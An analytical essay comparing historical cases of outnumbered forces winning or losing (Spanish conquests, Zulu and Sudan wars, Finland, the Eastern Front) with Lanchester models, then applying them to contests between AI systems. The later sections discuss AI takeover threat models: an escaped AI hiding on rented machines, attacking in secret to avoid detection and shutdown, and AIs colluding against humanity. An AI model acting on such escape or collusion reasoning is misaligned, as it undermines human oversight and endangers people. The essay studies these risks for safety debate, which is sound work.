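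## When does an edge in battle decide the whole war?

An edge in battle usually decides a war only if the better side can win before its enemy replaces its losses and learns to fight differently. Small Spanish expeditions brought down the Aztec and Inca states, but they had help from local allies, disease and civil war. Germany destroyed much of the Red Army in 1941 but still lost the war to the Soviet Union.

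### Pizarro in Peru

On November 16, 1532, Francisco Pizarro met the Inca ruler Atahualpa in the main square of Cajamarca, in northern Peru. Pizarro had 4 cannon, 12 early firearms and 168 men, 62 of them on horseback. Atahualpa brought between 3,000 and 8,000 attendants, most of them unarmed, and left his army outside the town. The Spaniards rushed out of the surrounding buildings, seized Atahualpa and killed at least 2,000 of his followers. Only one person on the Spanish side died, an enslaved man.

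The Spaniards were outnumbered by between 18 and 48 to one, so under the square law they would have needed a quality multiplier of between about 300 and 2,300. But the law assumes that everyone on both sides is fighting, and most of the people in the square had no weapons and no room to move. MacKay (2005) suggests in *Lanchester combat models* that when a few very effective fighters face a crowd, the crowd can't take advantage of its numbers, and the battle may follow the linear law at first.

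Several things contributed to the Spanish victory in Peru:

- **Weapons.** Steel swords, armor and horses made killing on this scale possible. A dozen slow-loading guns can't have done much of it.
- **Surprise.** It let the Spaniards attack while the Inca army was out of reach.
- **Capture of the ruler.** Atahualpa gave orders from captivity for about eight months, and his generals did not attack. Pizarro had him executed in July 1533.
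- **Civil war.** Atahualpa had only just defeated his half-brother Huáscar. Many of Huáscar's supporters, and peoples who resented Inca rule, joined the Spaniards. Pizarro's force of 250 to 300 Spaniards had perhaps 40,000 allies when it took the capital, Cusco, in November 1533.
- **Disease.** The civil war followed the death of the previous ruler, Huayna Capac. He may have died of smallpox that spread ahead of the Spaniards, but the cause is uncertain.

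The Incas learned to fight where horses were of little use. In 1536 they began a ten-month siege of Cusco and trapped Spanish relief columns in mountain gorges. But by then the Spaniards had thousands of men in Peru and many more allies. The ambush at Cajamarca gave Pizarro an enormous head start but not the whole empire, since an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

### Cortés in Mexico

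Hernán Cortés also captured a ruler, but that didn't win him the war. He landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers and took the Aztec ruler Moctezuma hostage in the capital, Tenochtitlan. The Aztecs eventually stopped obeying Moctezuma and chose a new leader. The Spaniards had steel, guns and horses, but in the summer of 1520 the Aztecs drove them out of the city and killed several hundred of them.

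Cortés survived because of Tlaxcala, a state of perhaps 300,000 people surrounded by Aztec territory. The Tlaxcalans had fought him when he first arrived, then joined him against the Aztecs, their old enemy. They took him in after his defeat in 1520 and helped him return the following year.

At the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521, Cortés had about 1,000 to 1,400 Spaniards and between 50,000 and 200,000 local allies, against around 80,000 defending warriors. Spaniards made up at most 3 percent of his force. Cortés may well have had the larger army in this decisive battle, although people often cite the conquest in arguments about AI as a case of a few hundred men defeating an empire.

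The allies also suffered most of the deaths, with about 20,000 killed compared with 450 to 860 Spaniards. On June 30, 1521, the defenders lured the attackers into a trap, captured dozens of Spaniards and killed or captured some 2,000 allies. Many of the other allies then went home, and the attack stalled until they returned.

Smallpox had reached the city in the autumn of 1520 and killed Moctezuma's successor and a large share of the population. It killed Tlaxcalans too, including a ruler who was one of Cortés's main supporters. But hardly any Spaniards died of it, and a city under siege could not easily replace its leaders or its soldiers.

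The Spaniards still made an important contribution. Tlaxcala had fought the Aztecs for decades without defeating them. Cortés built 13 sailing ships with cannon, which cut the island city off from food and protected the attackers on the narrow causeways leading to it. This let more of their very large army take part. Atkinson and colleagues calculate that a force that can use less than half its troops at once gains more by getting more of them into the fight than by adding reserves.

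Neither the Spaniards nor the Tlaxcalans had been able to take the city alone. The value of Spanish weapons depended on the army that fought beside the Spaniards, so it is impossible to say what percentage of the victory was due to the weapons.

### Omdurman and Isandlwana

In the late 19th century, two British-led armies with modern rifles faced larger African armies that relied mainly on spears and older guns. One suffered a disastrous defeat, and the other won with almost no losses.

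| | Isandlwana, 1879 | Omdurman, 1898 |
|---|---|---|
| British-led force | About 1,800 | About 25,000 |
| Opponents | About 20,000 Zulus | About 50,000 Sudanese |
| Odds against the British-led force | 11 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| British-led deaths | About 1,300 | About 50 |
| Opponents' deaths | 1,000 or more | About 11,000 |

Under the square law, the force at Isandlwana needed a multiplier of about 120, and the one at Omdurman needed only 4. The weapons gap had also widened by Omdurman, where the British and their Egyptian and Sudanese troops had dozens of machine guns and artillery pieces, some on river gunboats. The defenders at Isandlwana had single-shot rifles and two light guns.

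The commanders' decisions made the difference larger. Before Isandlwana, Lord Chelmsford took about half his main column to look for the Zulu army. He left a camp without trenches or a ring of wagons, and its defenders spread out in a thin line. The Zulus, who had hidden nearby, attacked from several sides at once. At Omdurman, Herbert Kitchener kept his army together with its back to the Nile, and the Sudanese leader sent his men across open ground in daylight. A night attack would have made Kitchener's guns much less useful.

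A smaller fight shows how much the defenders' position mattered. Hours after Isandlwana, about 150 soldiers with the same rifles held the mission station at Rorke's Drift against 3,000 to 4,000 Zulus. The odds were worse than at Isandlwana, at more than 20 to one, but the defenders fought from behind barricades of grain bags and biscuit boxes.

The Zulu victory didn't decide the war either. Britain sent reinforcements, and its commanders began to fortify their camps and fight in tight squares. Less than six months later, the British destroyed the Zulu army as a fighting force at Ulundi, with fewer than 20 of their own men killed. The Zulu king could not replace the experienced warriors he had lost. At Omdurman, in contrast, the Sudanese leader had committed almost his entire army, and a single morning's fighting ended his state.

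### How replacements cancel an edge

The square law assumes that no reinforcements arrive. The Mathematical Association of America describes the usual way to include them, which is to add a term to each of the aimed-fire equations:

dB/dt = −rR + *u*

dR/dt = −bB + *v*

Here *u* and *v* are the numbers of replacements that Blue and Red receive per unit of time.

Suppose Blue starts with 100 units and Red with 200. Each month, a Blue unit destroys 0.6 Red units on average and a Red unit destroys 0.05 Blue units. Blue's kill rate is therefore 12 times Red's, far more than the fourfold rate it needs under the square law. Without replacements, Blue would win in the fourth month with about 77 units left.

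Now suppose that Red receives 60 new units a month and Blue receives none. The table shows the calculation one month at a time, a method that MacKay recommends for students who don't know calculus.

| Months | Blue left | Red left | Blue lost so far | Red lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 80 | 206 | 20 | 114 |
| 4 | 59 | 236 | 41 | 204 |
| 6 | 34 | 293 | 66 | 267 |
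| 8 | 3 | 381 | 97 | 299 |
| 9 | 0 | 439 | 100 | 301 |

Blue destroys three Red units overall for each one it loses, and almost six for each one over the first two months, but it still runs out of units first. Red's army never shrinks, so Blue's losses never slow down, and each month Blue has fewer units left to shoot back.

Rewriting the second equation makes the reason clearer:

dR/dt = −b(B − *v*/*b*)

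Red's replacements have the same effect as taking *v*/*b* Blue units out of the firing line. In the example this is 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100, which is Blue's whole army. Blue's replacements cancel *u*/*r* Red units in the same way, so 10 new Blue units a month would be just enough to keep both armies at their original size. The square law applies to the units that remain after these subtractions. If Blue gets no replacements, it wins as long as Red gets fewer than about 25 a month.

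Delay matters as much as quantity. If Red's first replacements took four months to arrive, they would find the war already over.

Real countries can't send replacements at a constant rate forever. *War Duration*, a set of lecture notes from Florida State University, describes a model that Bellany published in 1999, in which each side has a maximum size and replaces troops faster the further it falls below that size. If each side's fastest rate of replacement exceeds the rate of losses that the other could inflict at full strength, the war settles into a stalemate. Bellany thought this was the normal state of modern war. He concluded that countries often win by attacking the enemy's supplies and economy instead of its army, and that the Falklands War of 1982 was short partly because neither side could easily resupply. *War Duration* notes that other people might not draw the same conclusions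 from the same equations.

### Finland, 1939–40

The Soviet Union invaded Finland on November 30, 1939. In December, long Soviet columns got stuck on narrow forest roads, and Finnish ski troops split them into sections and destroyed them one by one. Over the whole war, at least 127,000 Soviet soldiers died or went missing, about five for each of the roughly 26,000 Finns who died.

But the Soviet Union had around 46 times Finland's population, and its army learned quickly. In January its commanders halted the main attacks, brought in more troops and artillery, and had infantry and tanks practice together against copies of Finnish bunkers. In February they broke through the main Finnish defensive line. By March the Finns were short of shells and had almost no fresh troops, and they accepted Soviet terms after 105 days of war.

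Finland gave up about a tenth of its territory but kept its independence, which many other countries on the Soviet border soon lost. Its edge in battle couldn't win the war, but it probably made conquest seem not worth the effort, especially when Britain and France were considering sending help.

### Germany against the Soviet Union

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on June 22, 1941, with a plan that depended on speed. The Germans assumed they could destroy most of the Red Army near the border (Glantz 1987, *The Great Patriotic War and the Maturation of Soviet Operational Art*).

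They came close. According to Glantz (2001), in *The Soviet-German War 1941-1945*, the Red Army began with 5.5 million men and lost at least 4.4 million by the end of the year. But it raised the equivalent of 821 divisions while losing 229. Many of the new units were small and badly trained, but there were enough of them to stop the Germans outside Moscow in December. Glantz considers this the point at which Germany could no longer win.

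When the Germans invaded, they and their allies had more men at the front, almost 3.8 million against 2.7 million Soviet troops in the theater. The Soviet advantage in numbers came later, as replacements arrived. It was 1.4 to 1 by June 1942, 1.9 to 1 by June 1944 and 3.3 to 1 by April 1945.

A long front made this worse for the Germans. Operation Barbarossa's *Why the presentation ‘The Numbers Say it All’ is misleading* (2017), a self-published essay that defends the traditional view of German superiority, argues that on a front of 2,000 kilometers or more, the larger army can hold the line everywhere and still gather an overwhelming force where it chooses. It can then break through in two places and surround the defenders in between, even if they are much better soldiers.

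### Did the German edge shrink?

The loss figures suggest that it did, but the size of the change depends on which losses one includes. The table combines Glantz's troop numbers with two sets of loss ratios from Operation Barbarossa.

| Year | Soviet troops ÷ Axis troops | Soviet losses per German loss, including wounded and sick | Soviet losses per Axis loss, only dead, missing and captured |
|---|---|---|---|
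| 1941 | 0.7 (June) | 7.4 | 12.2 |
| 1942 | 1.4 (June) | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| 1943 | 1.7 (July) | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 1944 | 1.9 (June) | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 1945 | 3.3 (April) | No figure | 0.4 |

The last column exaggerates the change because Soviet losses in 1941 include huge numbers of men captured in encirclements, and Axis losses in 1945 include mass surrenders by an army that had already lost. The column that includes wounded and sick is a better guide to the fighting, though its German figures leave out the air force and the Waffen-SS. Historians also disagree about the totals. *The Price of Victory*, a History of War book review, reports that official Russian researchers have reduced the ratio for the whole war to only 1.1 to 1.

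Under the square law, part of the decline in the loss ratio came from numbers rather than quality. The growth in the Soviet numerical advantage between 1942 and 1944 would by itself have cut the ratio by about a quarter. The ratio that includes wounded and sick fell by almost half, so the German quality multiplier would have fallen by about a third. Under the linear law, numbers don't affect the loss ratio, so the multiplier would have fallen by almost half.

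Dupuy's combat effectiveness values (CEVs) are weak evidence of a similar decline, because the figures for 1943 and 1944 aren't really comparable. WW2 Weapons' *Performance on the Russian Front* gives the Germans a CEV of 2.35 to 2.68 for one sector of the Battle of Kursk in 1943, and 1.34 to 1.88 for the whole front in 1944. The 1944 figure is the Soviet advantage in numbers divided by a defensive bonus of 1.3. That is the CEV the Germans would have needed to fight to a draw, but they were retreating for most of that year. The same page also has a score based on casualties, which is higher for 1944 than for Kursk.

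There is better evidence that the Red Army set out to learn. An office of its General Staff studied the experience of the war and published a regular series of reports for officers. The Presidential Library's *Collection of materials on the study of the experience of war* lists an issue from early 1943 with articles on mountain fighting, an artillery attack near Rzhev and the use of trucks on the Stalingrad front. The series had reached number 17 by the spring of 1945, according to the catalog entry for the General Staff's *A collection of materials on the study of war experience* (1945).

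According to Glantz, the Soviet high command kept ordering counterattacks in 1941 that its troops could not carry out, and it did not fully understand the problem until mid-1942. After losing most of its prewar army, it switched to simpler units that inexperienced officers could manage, then built larger and more complicated ones as those officers improved. German training got worse over the same period because Germany was running short of time and men.

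The average Soviet soldier may not have improved nearly as much. An army that loses millions of men has to send their replacements to the front after little training, which leads to more heavy losses. In the third quarter of 1943, the Red Army at the front was about twice as large as in the same quarter of 1941, but German losses were about the same, at roughly half a million, so the Red Army had not clearly become deadlier man for man. Its own losses fell from more than 80 percent of its strength in a quarter to about 36 percent, so it had become much harder to destroy.

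So the German edge probably shrank, but Germany was losing the war long before that edge disappeared. At Kursk, the Germans still inflicted about four casualties for each one they suffered.

### What makes an early edge final

The size of an army's edge in battle is a poor guide to whether it will decide a war. By Dupuy's estimates, Germany had a much smaller edge over the French than over the Russians, yet it defeated France in six weeks in 1940 and never defeated the Soviet Union. The French army had much less room to retreat than the Soviet army, and no time to rebuild after the Germans cut off its best units in the north.

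France also had a government that could order everyone to stop fighting, and it did. Capturing or persuading a central authority can end a war that would otherwise take years, provided people keep obeying that authority. Atahualpa's generals obeyed him for months after the Spaniards captured him, but the Aztecs replaced Moctezuma once he was a captive. The Mapuche of southern Chile had no single ruler for the Spaniards to seize. They killed the Spanish governor in 1553, learned to fight on horseback and kept most of their land for another three centuries.

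An attacker that can recruit local allies can replace its losses, and every new ally may be one fewer for the enemy. Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and would have run out of men very quickly without the Tlaxcalans. The Germans had a similar opportunity in 1941, when many people in Ukraine and the Baltic states at first welcomed them as liberators from Stalin, but the Germans responded with mass murder, forced labor and starvation. *Operation Barbarossa* cites an estimate that a million partisans may have been fighting behind German lines by mid-1944.

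A force with an edge may have months or years before its enemy adapts. The Soviets needed about two months to change their methods in Finland, and the British needed less than six months to recover from Isandlwana. The Red Army took about a year and a half to go from the disasters of 1941 to its victory at Stalingrad. The Incas took more than three years to mount their siege of Cusco, partly because their rulers spent much of that time as prisoners or allies of the Spaniards.

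## Which lessons from war carry over to rival AI systems?

The lessons of war about surprise, allies and time probably carry over to AI better than the figures do. No one has measured how far quality can make up for numbers when AI systems are in open conflict, and software differs from soldiers in ways that could make the required edge much larger or much smaller than it is for armies.

### Could a modest lead be enough?

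In a 2020 essay, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued from the conquests of Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque that an outnumbered AI system could win. In 1506, Afonso helped the Portuguese king plan to control the trade of the Indian Ocean by seizing its main ports. He usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, but by Kokotajlo's account he had carried out the plan by 1513.

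Afonso is the most useful of the three for the argument, because neither plague nor civil war helped him. In several battles his enemies had more cannon than he did. Portuguese ships, armor and guns were better, but not dramatically so. Kokotajlo thinks strategic and diplomatic skill explains the rest of Afonso's success. He thinks this skill came from experience, since the Portuguese had been capturing ports around Africa for more than a century. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico, even with Cortés's equipment and training in how to use it.

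Kokotajlo concludes that an AI would not need godlike technology to take over. It might succeed in a world full of weaker AIs, most of them under human control, if it were "better, but not that much better" than the others. He was answering people who thought a conqueror must be stronger than the rest of the world combined. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he called their picture of military takeover simplistic.

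The conquests show that a small group can end up in charge of a much larger one. But Cortés relied on a large army of local allies, so we can learn little from his victory about how much better a truly outnumbered side must be to win. Afonso wanted ports, not the empires behind them. Kokotajlo argues that he did not pick only the successes, since the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas and both fell. But the Spaniards did not always win; the Mapuche, for example, held them off.

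If he is right that the conquerors' advantage came from experience their enemies lacked, that advantage may not apply to rival AI systems that have all learned from much the same written history.

### Could weaker systems hold out?

Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that an AI with long-term plans would face humans using powerful AI tools, not the unaided humans people usually picture. These tools would have short-term goals, such as writing a program or designing a bridge. They compare this contest to competition between a company run entirely by AI and one with a human chief executive and AI engineers.

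They expect the first company to have little advantage, because the future soon becomes too unpredictable for cleverness to help much, as in weather forecasting. Their evidence includes Swedish men's scores on army entrance tests, where heads of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors about 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, we would expect chief executives to come from the top 0.1 percent, about 3 standard deviations above average.

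The Swedish scores are weak evidence about AI because they cover only the range of human ability. The essay also describes reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) as having had very limited success outside games, but developers now use it to train AI for long programming tasks. The larger problem is that Barak and Edelman's argument depends on humans having tools about as good as the other side's. They expect AI to surpass people at hacking. If the stronger system is also better at hacking than its rivals' tools, it may not need a long-range plan.

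In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin argues more directly for the weaker side. Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was answering *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published that April. In one of its endings, an AI kills almost everyone in 2030, mainly with biological weapons. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in this story while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters.

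He guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 4, instant testing by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defenses by a factor of 1.5. Multiplied together, these would cut it by a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading.

Buterin doesn't claim that the defenders would come through unharmed. He thinks that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. His argument needs three things to be true:

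- Local authorities run physical security, and the leading AI does not control them all.
- The leading AI cannot hack everyone's defenses at once.
- It does not control information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare.

Kokotajlo (2025) replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that meeting these conditions would prevent a knockout blow but not a defeat. A country such as France might keep its power grid safe from hackers and still lose to an army of robots built by the world's two largest economies. He accepted that real events would probably be messier than the scenario.

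In the discussion below his post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superhuman AI could wipe out humanity, doubted that anyone would build the defenses in time. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. One example can't show that defenses always come late, but it does show that people can have the technology for a defense and still not build it in time.

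### Can one success end the contest?

A single event, rather than gradual losses, might decide a contest between AI systems. A break-in, for example, might give one system control of the computers its rivals run on. The contest would then resemble the missile exchanges described earlier, in which one ship can beat ten by firing first.

Whether repeated attempts lower the edge an attacker needs depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success. If nobody notices the failures, 20 attempts give the attacker a 64 percent chance of winning. Now suppose each attempt also has a 20 percent chance of failing and exposing the attacker, whose rivals then shut it down. Even with unlimited attempts, its chance of winning is 5 ÷ (5 + 20), or 20 percent. To have an even chance, it would have to be as likely to succeed as to be caught on each attempt.

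An attacker therefore needs a smaller edge if it can keep trying in secret, and a larger one if a single failure exposes it. Buterin's deterrent depends on failure exposing the attacker. It should work best on an AI with a secure position to lose, and less well on one that expects its developer to replace it soon.

### Who gains when both sides have more?

Cheap AI could let both attackers and defenders do far more than they do now. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when both sides of a conflict invest more. It finds that in several kinds of conflict, growing investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

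In one model of an invasion, a border has ten points where an attacker might cross. Each side can usefully fight with at most one unit at each point, and the attacker can break through only where it has more than twice the defender's strength.

- With two units on each side, the defender doesn't know where the attack will come and puts 0.2 of a unit at every point. The attacker sends one unit to each of two points, loses 0.4 of a unit at each, and gets 1.2 units through.
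- With five units on each side, the defender has 0.5 of a unit at every point, and nothing gets through.

In the first case, an attacker with only one unit would get 0.6 of a unit across, so it can succeed without better troops while outnumbered two to one. In the second, even ten attacking units would fail because they could not crowd together any more tightly, so only a better force could get through.

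Garfinkel and Dafoe apply the same reasoning to software flaws. An attacker can use a flaw only if the defender has missed it. If a program has N flaws, and the attacker finds A of them and the defender D, each searching at random, then

usable flaws = A × (N − D) / N

With ten flaws, the attacker can expect 2.5 usable ones if each side finds five, 0.9 if each finds nine, and none if each finds all ten. Better tools on both sides help the attacker until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. This favors the defender in the long run if programmers don't add new flaws faster than defenders find them. Buterin expects the same result, because developers could run the best flaw-finding AI on their code before releasing it.

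The formula is less reassuring when one side has the better AI, because a small edge can matter a great deal when only the last few flaws are left to find. If the attacker finds all ten flaws and the defender finds nine, the attacker always has one left to exploit, which may be enough for an attack to succeed.

Some conflicts may favor the attacker at every scale. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor works half the time, a quarter of the missiles get through. On average, 1 missile in a salvo of 4 hits the ship, and 10 in a salvo of 40 do, even though the ship fires ten times as many interceptors at the larger salvo. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defenders might do better against swarms of drones, because defending drones could hover around a target and block every approach, but they are unsure.

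Nobody yet knows which pattern will hold for AI. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* leaves open how AI hacking will affect the balance between attack and defense. It adds that an AI hacker can be useful even if it excels at only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication.

Death rates in war show no obvious trend over the centuries despite huge changes in weapons, which is somewhat reassuring. *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that deaths do not measure how easy it is to attack. For example, countries might fight less when attack is easy if each fears the other.

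### What counts as numbers?

Each side's share of the available computing power is a crude measure of the force ratio between rival AI systems, but a better one than the number of different models. Anyone with enough computers can run thousands of copies of a single model, so one model facing ten others may not be outnumbered.

| Leader's share of computing power | Odds against the leader | Required edge, linear law | Required edge, square law |
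|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30% | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 | 5.4 |
| 9% (the same as each of ten rivals) | 10 to 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 1% | 99 to 1 | 99 | About 9,800 |

A large developer's AI might therefore need only a modest edge in quality to beat ten smaller rivals combined. An AI that had escaped onto a few rented machines would need an enormous edge if it had to fight in the open, so it would have good reason to hide or look for allies.

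The better model may also need more computing power per copy. If it needs five times as much as its rival, the same machines can run only a fifth as many copies. Anyone who estimates a quality multiplier for AI therefore has to say whether it applies per copy or per unit of computing power.

An army may need months to replace a trained soldier, but a developer can restart a deleted copy of an AI in minutes, so attacks on individual copies would achieve little. To wear down a rival, an AI would have to take away the rival's computers, electricity, money or network access. Winning by attrition is therefore harder and requires a larger edge.

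In physical warfare, AI may make numbers more valuable. A 2026 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined this. According to MIT SSP's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, quantity against quality is one of the four competitions the report covers, and researchers are still at an early stage of understanding how AI will change fighting. ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won by whoever has the most expendable robots* describes a scenario in which 950 cheap drones beat a force of better ones. Under the square law, 950 cheap drones would evenly match 100 advanced ones, each with 90 times the kill rate of a cheap one.

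Some Chinese military writers have reached a similar conclusion. *Achieving Victory Through Quantity* (McCauley, 2026) describes an article in *PLA Daily*, the Chinese military's official newspaper, that uses the square law to argue for huge swarms of cheap, connected drones.

Most real battles have not followed the square law, so these calculations may exaggerate the value of numbers. But if software can direct a thousand drones as easily as ten, large groups will no longer be held back by coordination problems, and a smaller force will need a larger edge than it did in past battles.

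### Do copies share the same weaknesses?

A trick that fools one soldier may not fool the next, because soldiers differ. But copies of a model are identical, so an input that makes one misbehave will probably work on the others. Models from different companies may also be alike. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that even hundreds of competing companies would probably train their models with similar methods and data.

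Suppose an attack has a 30 percent chance of working against any one of ten rivals.

| | Chance of beating all ten | Chance of beating at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rivals with unrelated weaknesses | About 6 in a million | 97% |
| Ten identical rivals | 30% | 30% |

When defenders share weaknesses, an attacker that must beat all of them needs a smaller edge, but one that must get past only one of them needs a larger edge. An AI trying to take over would usually have to beat nearly all its rivals, so similarity among them should help it. But the leading AI's copies are also identical to each other, so a weaker rival that found a flaw in one could use it against all of them.

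Similar defenders also gain less from their numbers when they search for flaws, because they tend to find the same ones. In a program with 100 flaws, the attacker might find 60 and each of ten weaker defenders 20. If the defenders search independently and share what they find, together they will find about 89 and leave the attacker about 6 usable flaws. If all ten find the same 20, the attacker will have about 48.

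Defenders benefit when they find the same flaws as the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that this overlap might be more common with automated tools than among human hackers, because highly optimized tools may tend to find the same flaws.

### Will the weaker systems act together?

Fighting rivals one at a time should lower the edge an AI needs, as it does for an army. Consider a leader with 30 percent of the computing power and ten rivals with 7 percent each. If all ten fight together, the leader needs an edge of 5.4 under the square law. If it fights them one at a time, it needs an edge of 10 × 7² ÷ 30², or about 0.54, so it could win with a worse model than theirs.

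Winning rivals over is better still. If three of the ten joined the leader, its side would have 51 percent of the computing power and would need no edge in quality. In Kokotajlo's view of how *AI 2027* would unfold, something like this happens without any fighting. The leading companies buy up their competitors, partner with them or drive them out of business, and hardly anyone is left to build Buterin's defenses. This is probably the closest parallel with Cortés.

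Rival AIs might also side with one another against people. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, thinks that several AIs with goals of their own could probably work together to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. If he is right, counting the weaker systems as defenders would be a mistake.

Tom Davidson was more optimistic. He thought a single AI that made a deal with humans could expose the others, and humans could use contracts and courts to make their promises believable. AIs planning to seize power by lying and breaking the law would have less reason to trust one another. He compared them to revolutionaries, who often turn on each other after destroying the rule of law.

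Finnveden doubted that people would offer the AIs enough, or be able to tell which of them were lying. Barak and Edelman give one reason for hope on the second point, that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. But promises are harder to check than proofs, because a promise depends on what the AI intends to do later.

The required edge can fall below 1 if the leader divides or recruits its rivals. It stays high only if most rivals resist together, which depends at least as much on governments and the rivals' owners as on how capable the rivals are.

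### How quickly can rivals copy a lead?

Rivals might copy a software advantage much faster than the year and a half the Red Army needed to recover from its defeats in 1941. Anyone who steals a model's files gets all its skills at once, while no army can copy another's veterans. Rivals can also learn from published research or hire the people who did the work.

If rivals can quickly copy what gives a leader its edge, the leader needs a larger edge at the start because it has less time to win. It could also be more tempted to attack early, since its edge would shrink if it waited.

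However, the leader also keeps improving. Kokotajlo thinks a six-month lead is probably too long for the defenders to overcome, because AI would be speeding up its own development by then. He would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the leader. Even then, at least one of them would need a trustworthy AI, and he expects that making an AI trustworthy would set a company back by more than three months.

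Davidson thought a six-month lag would be fine, because a takeover and the construction it requires would take years. Their disagreement is partly about how much six months is worth. Buterin wrote in 2025 that the length of task AI could complete alone had been doubling about every seven months. At that pace, an AI with a six-month lead could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as its rival could. If the doubling time fell to one month, the same lead would let it complete tasks 64 times as long. A lead measured in months is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how fast AI is improving. These figures can't be used as quality multipliers, because task length isn't a measure of fighting strength.

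Copying a model doesn't instantly copy everything built with it. A software fix can reach millions of computers within days, but fitting buildings with air filters or setting up a drone factory takes much longer. The weaker systems might therefore catch up with the leader in hacking while the people they protect are still exposed to physical attack.

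## What do contests between AI systems show about quality and numbers?

Many attempts by a weak AI system can match one attempt by a much stronger system, but usually only if something reliable checks the answers. Teams of AI agents often lose some of the advantage of numbers because they coordinate poorly. This evidence comes from games, coding tests and practice networks. None of the experiments set one strong AI system against a group of slightly weaker ones that could adapt and fight back, so they don't directly measure how large an edge the stronger system would need to win.

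### How far apart are the leading systems?

On Game Arena, a platform run by Google DeepMind and the data-science site Kaggle, AI models play each other at ten games, including chess, poker and bargaining. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, report 147,015 matches between 39 models. They rate the models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A model rated D points above its opponent can expect to score

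1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest rating in November 2026.

| Opponent of Gemini 4 Carbon | Rank of 39 | Rating gap | Carbon's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2 | 63 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 3 | 68 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 4 | 111 | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 10 | 197 | 76% |
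| GPT-6 Luna (OpenAI) | 39 | 346 | 88% |

The leaders are close together, and even the lowest-rated model can expect about one point in eight against the best one.

These gaps are not quality multipliers, partly because a win rate depends on the size of the fight. In the duel model used earlier, a 59 percent chance of winning one-on-one means a kill rate 1.4 times the opponent's. If 1,000 of the better units fought 1,000 of the weaker ones, the better side would almost always win. Chess also has no equivalent of extra soldiers, since ten copies of GPT-6 Luna playing as a team would still get one move per turn.

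Test scores are no easier to convert into an equivalent number of systems. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that an AI carries out by typing commands into a computer, the best systems succeed 87.4 percent of the time. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) reports 28.8 percent for the best models small enough to run on a consumer device. The leaders therefore succeed 3 times as often, the small models fail almost 6 times as often, and the leaders' odds of success are about 17 times higher. None of these ratios measures how many small models would match one leader.

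The ratio also changes with the difficulty of the test. GLM-5.2, a strong model that anyone can download, succeeds 1.3 times as often as the small model Tmax-9B on an easier set of tasks and twice as often on Terminal-Bench.

Game Arena gives each side one player regardless of cost, so it measures quality per copy rather than quality for a given amount of computing power. Plomecka and colleagues put the average cost of a turn at 27.74 cents for Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.24 cents for Gemini 4 Argon and 0.13 cents for GPT-6 Luna. One Carbon turn therefore costs as much as almost four Argon turns or more than 200 Luna turns.

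An average over ten games can also hide large differences. In an earlier round, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had almost the same overall rating, but Opus 5 won their matches at every board game except chess, while Sol won at poker and bargaining. Each model did more reasoning per turn in the games it won. These games give both sides equal rules and starting positions, but a real conflict would not.

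### Battles in StarCraft

In the strategy game StarCraft, unlike chess, numbers and quality can both vary. Stanescu, Barriga and Buro (2015), in *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft*, used a formula in which an army's strength is

effectiveness × numbersⁿ

In simulated battles between mixed armies, an exponent of about 1.56, roughly midway between the linear law (1) and the square law (2), gave the best predictions on average. At that value, the outnumbered side needs a quality edge of about 2.9 at two to one, 5.5 at three to one and 36 at ten to one.

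These figures are higher than most estimates from historical battles, probably in part because the simulated armies fought to the death without reinforcements, much as Lanchester assumed. The exponent is an average over units that shoot and units that fight hand to hand. Both sides followed the same simple script, so neither could gain by using its units better.

The formula predicted the winner in 93 percent of new simulated battles. Stanescu and colleagues then used it in a program that played full games of StarCraft, to decide when to attack and when to retreat. The program won 64 percent of its games with the formula, compared with 61 percent when it made these decisions by simulation. It won 70 percent when it first learned separate strength values for each opponent from earlier games. This fits the earlier point that a quality multiplier holds only against a particular opponent, although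 the opponents did not study the program in return.

Later researchers concentrated on how the units fight. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) introduced a set of small battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit on one side, and the game's built-in script controls the enemy. Several of these battles match marines against a larger number of marines:

- 5 against 6, where the square law requires an edge of 1.44
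- 10 against 11, where it requires 1.21
- 27 against 30, where it requires 1.23.

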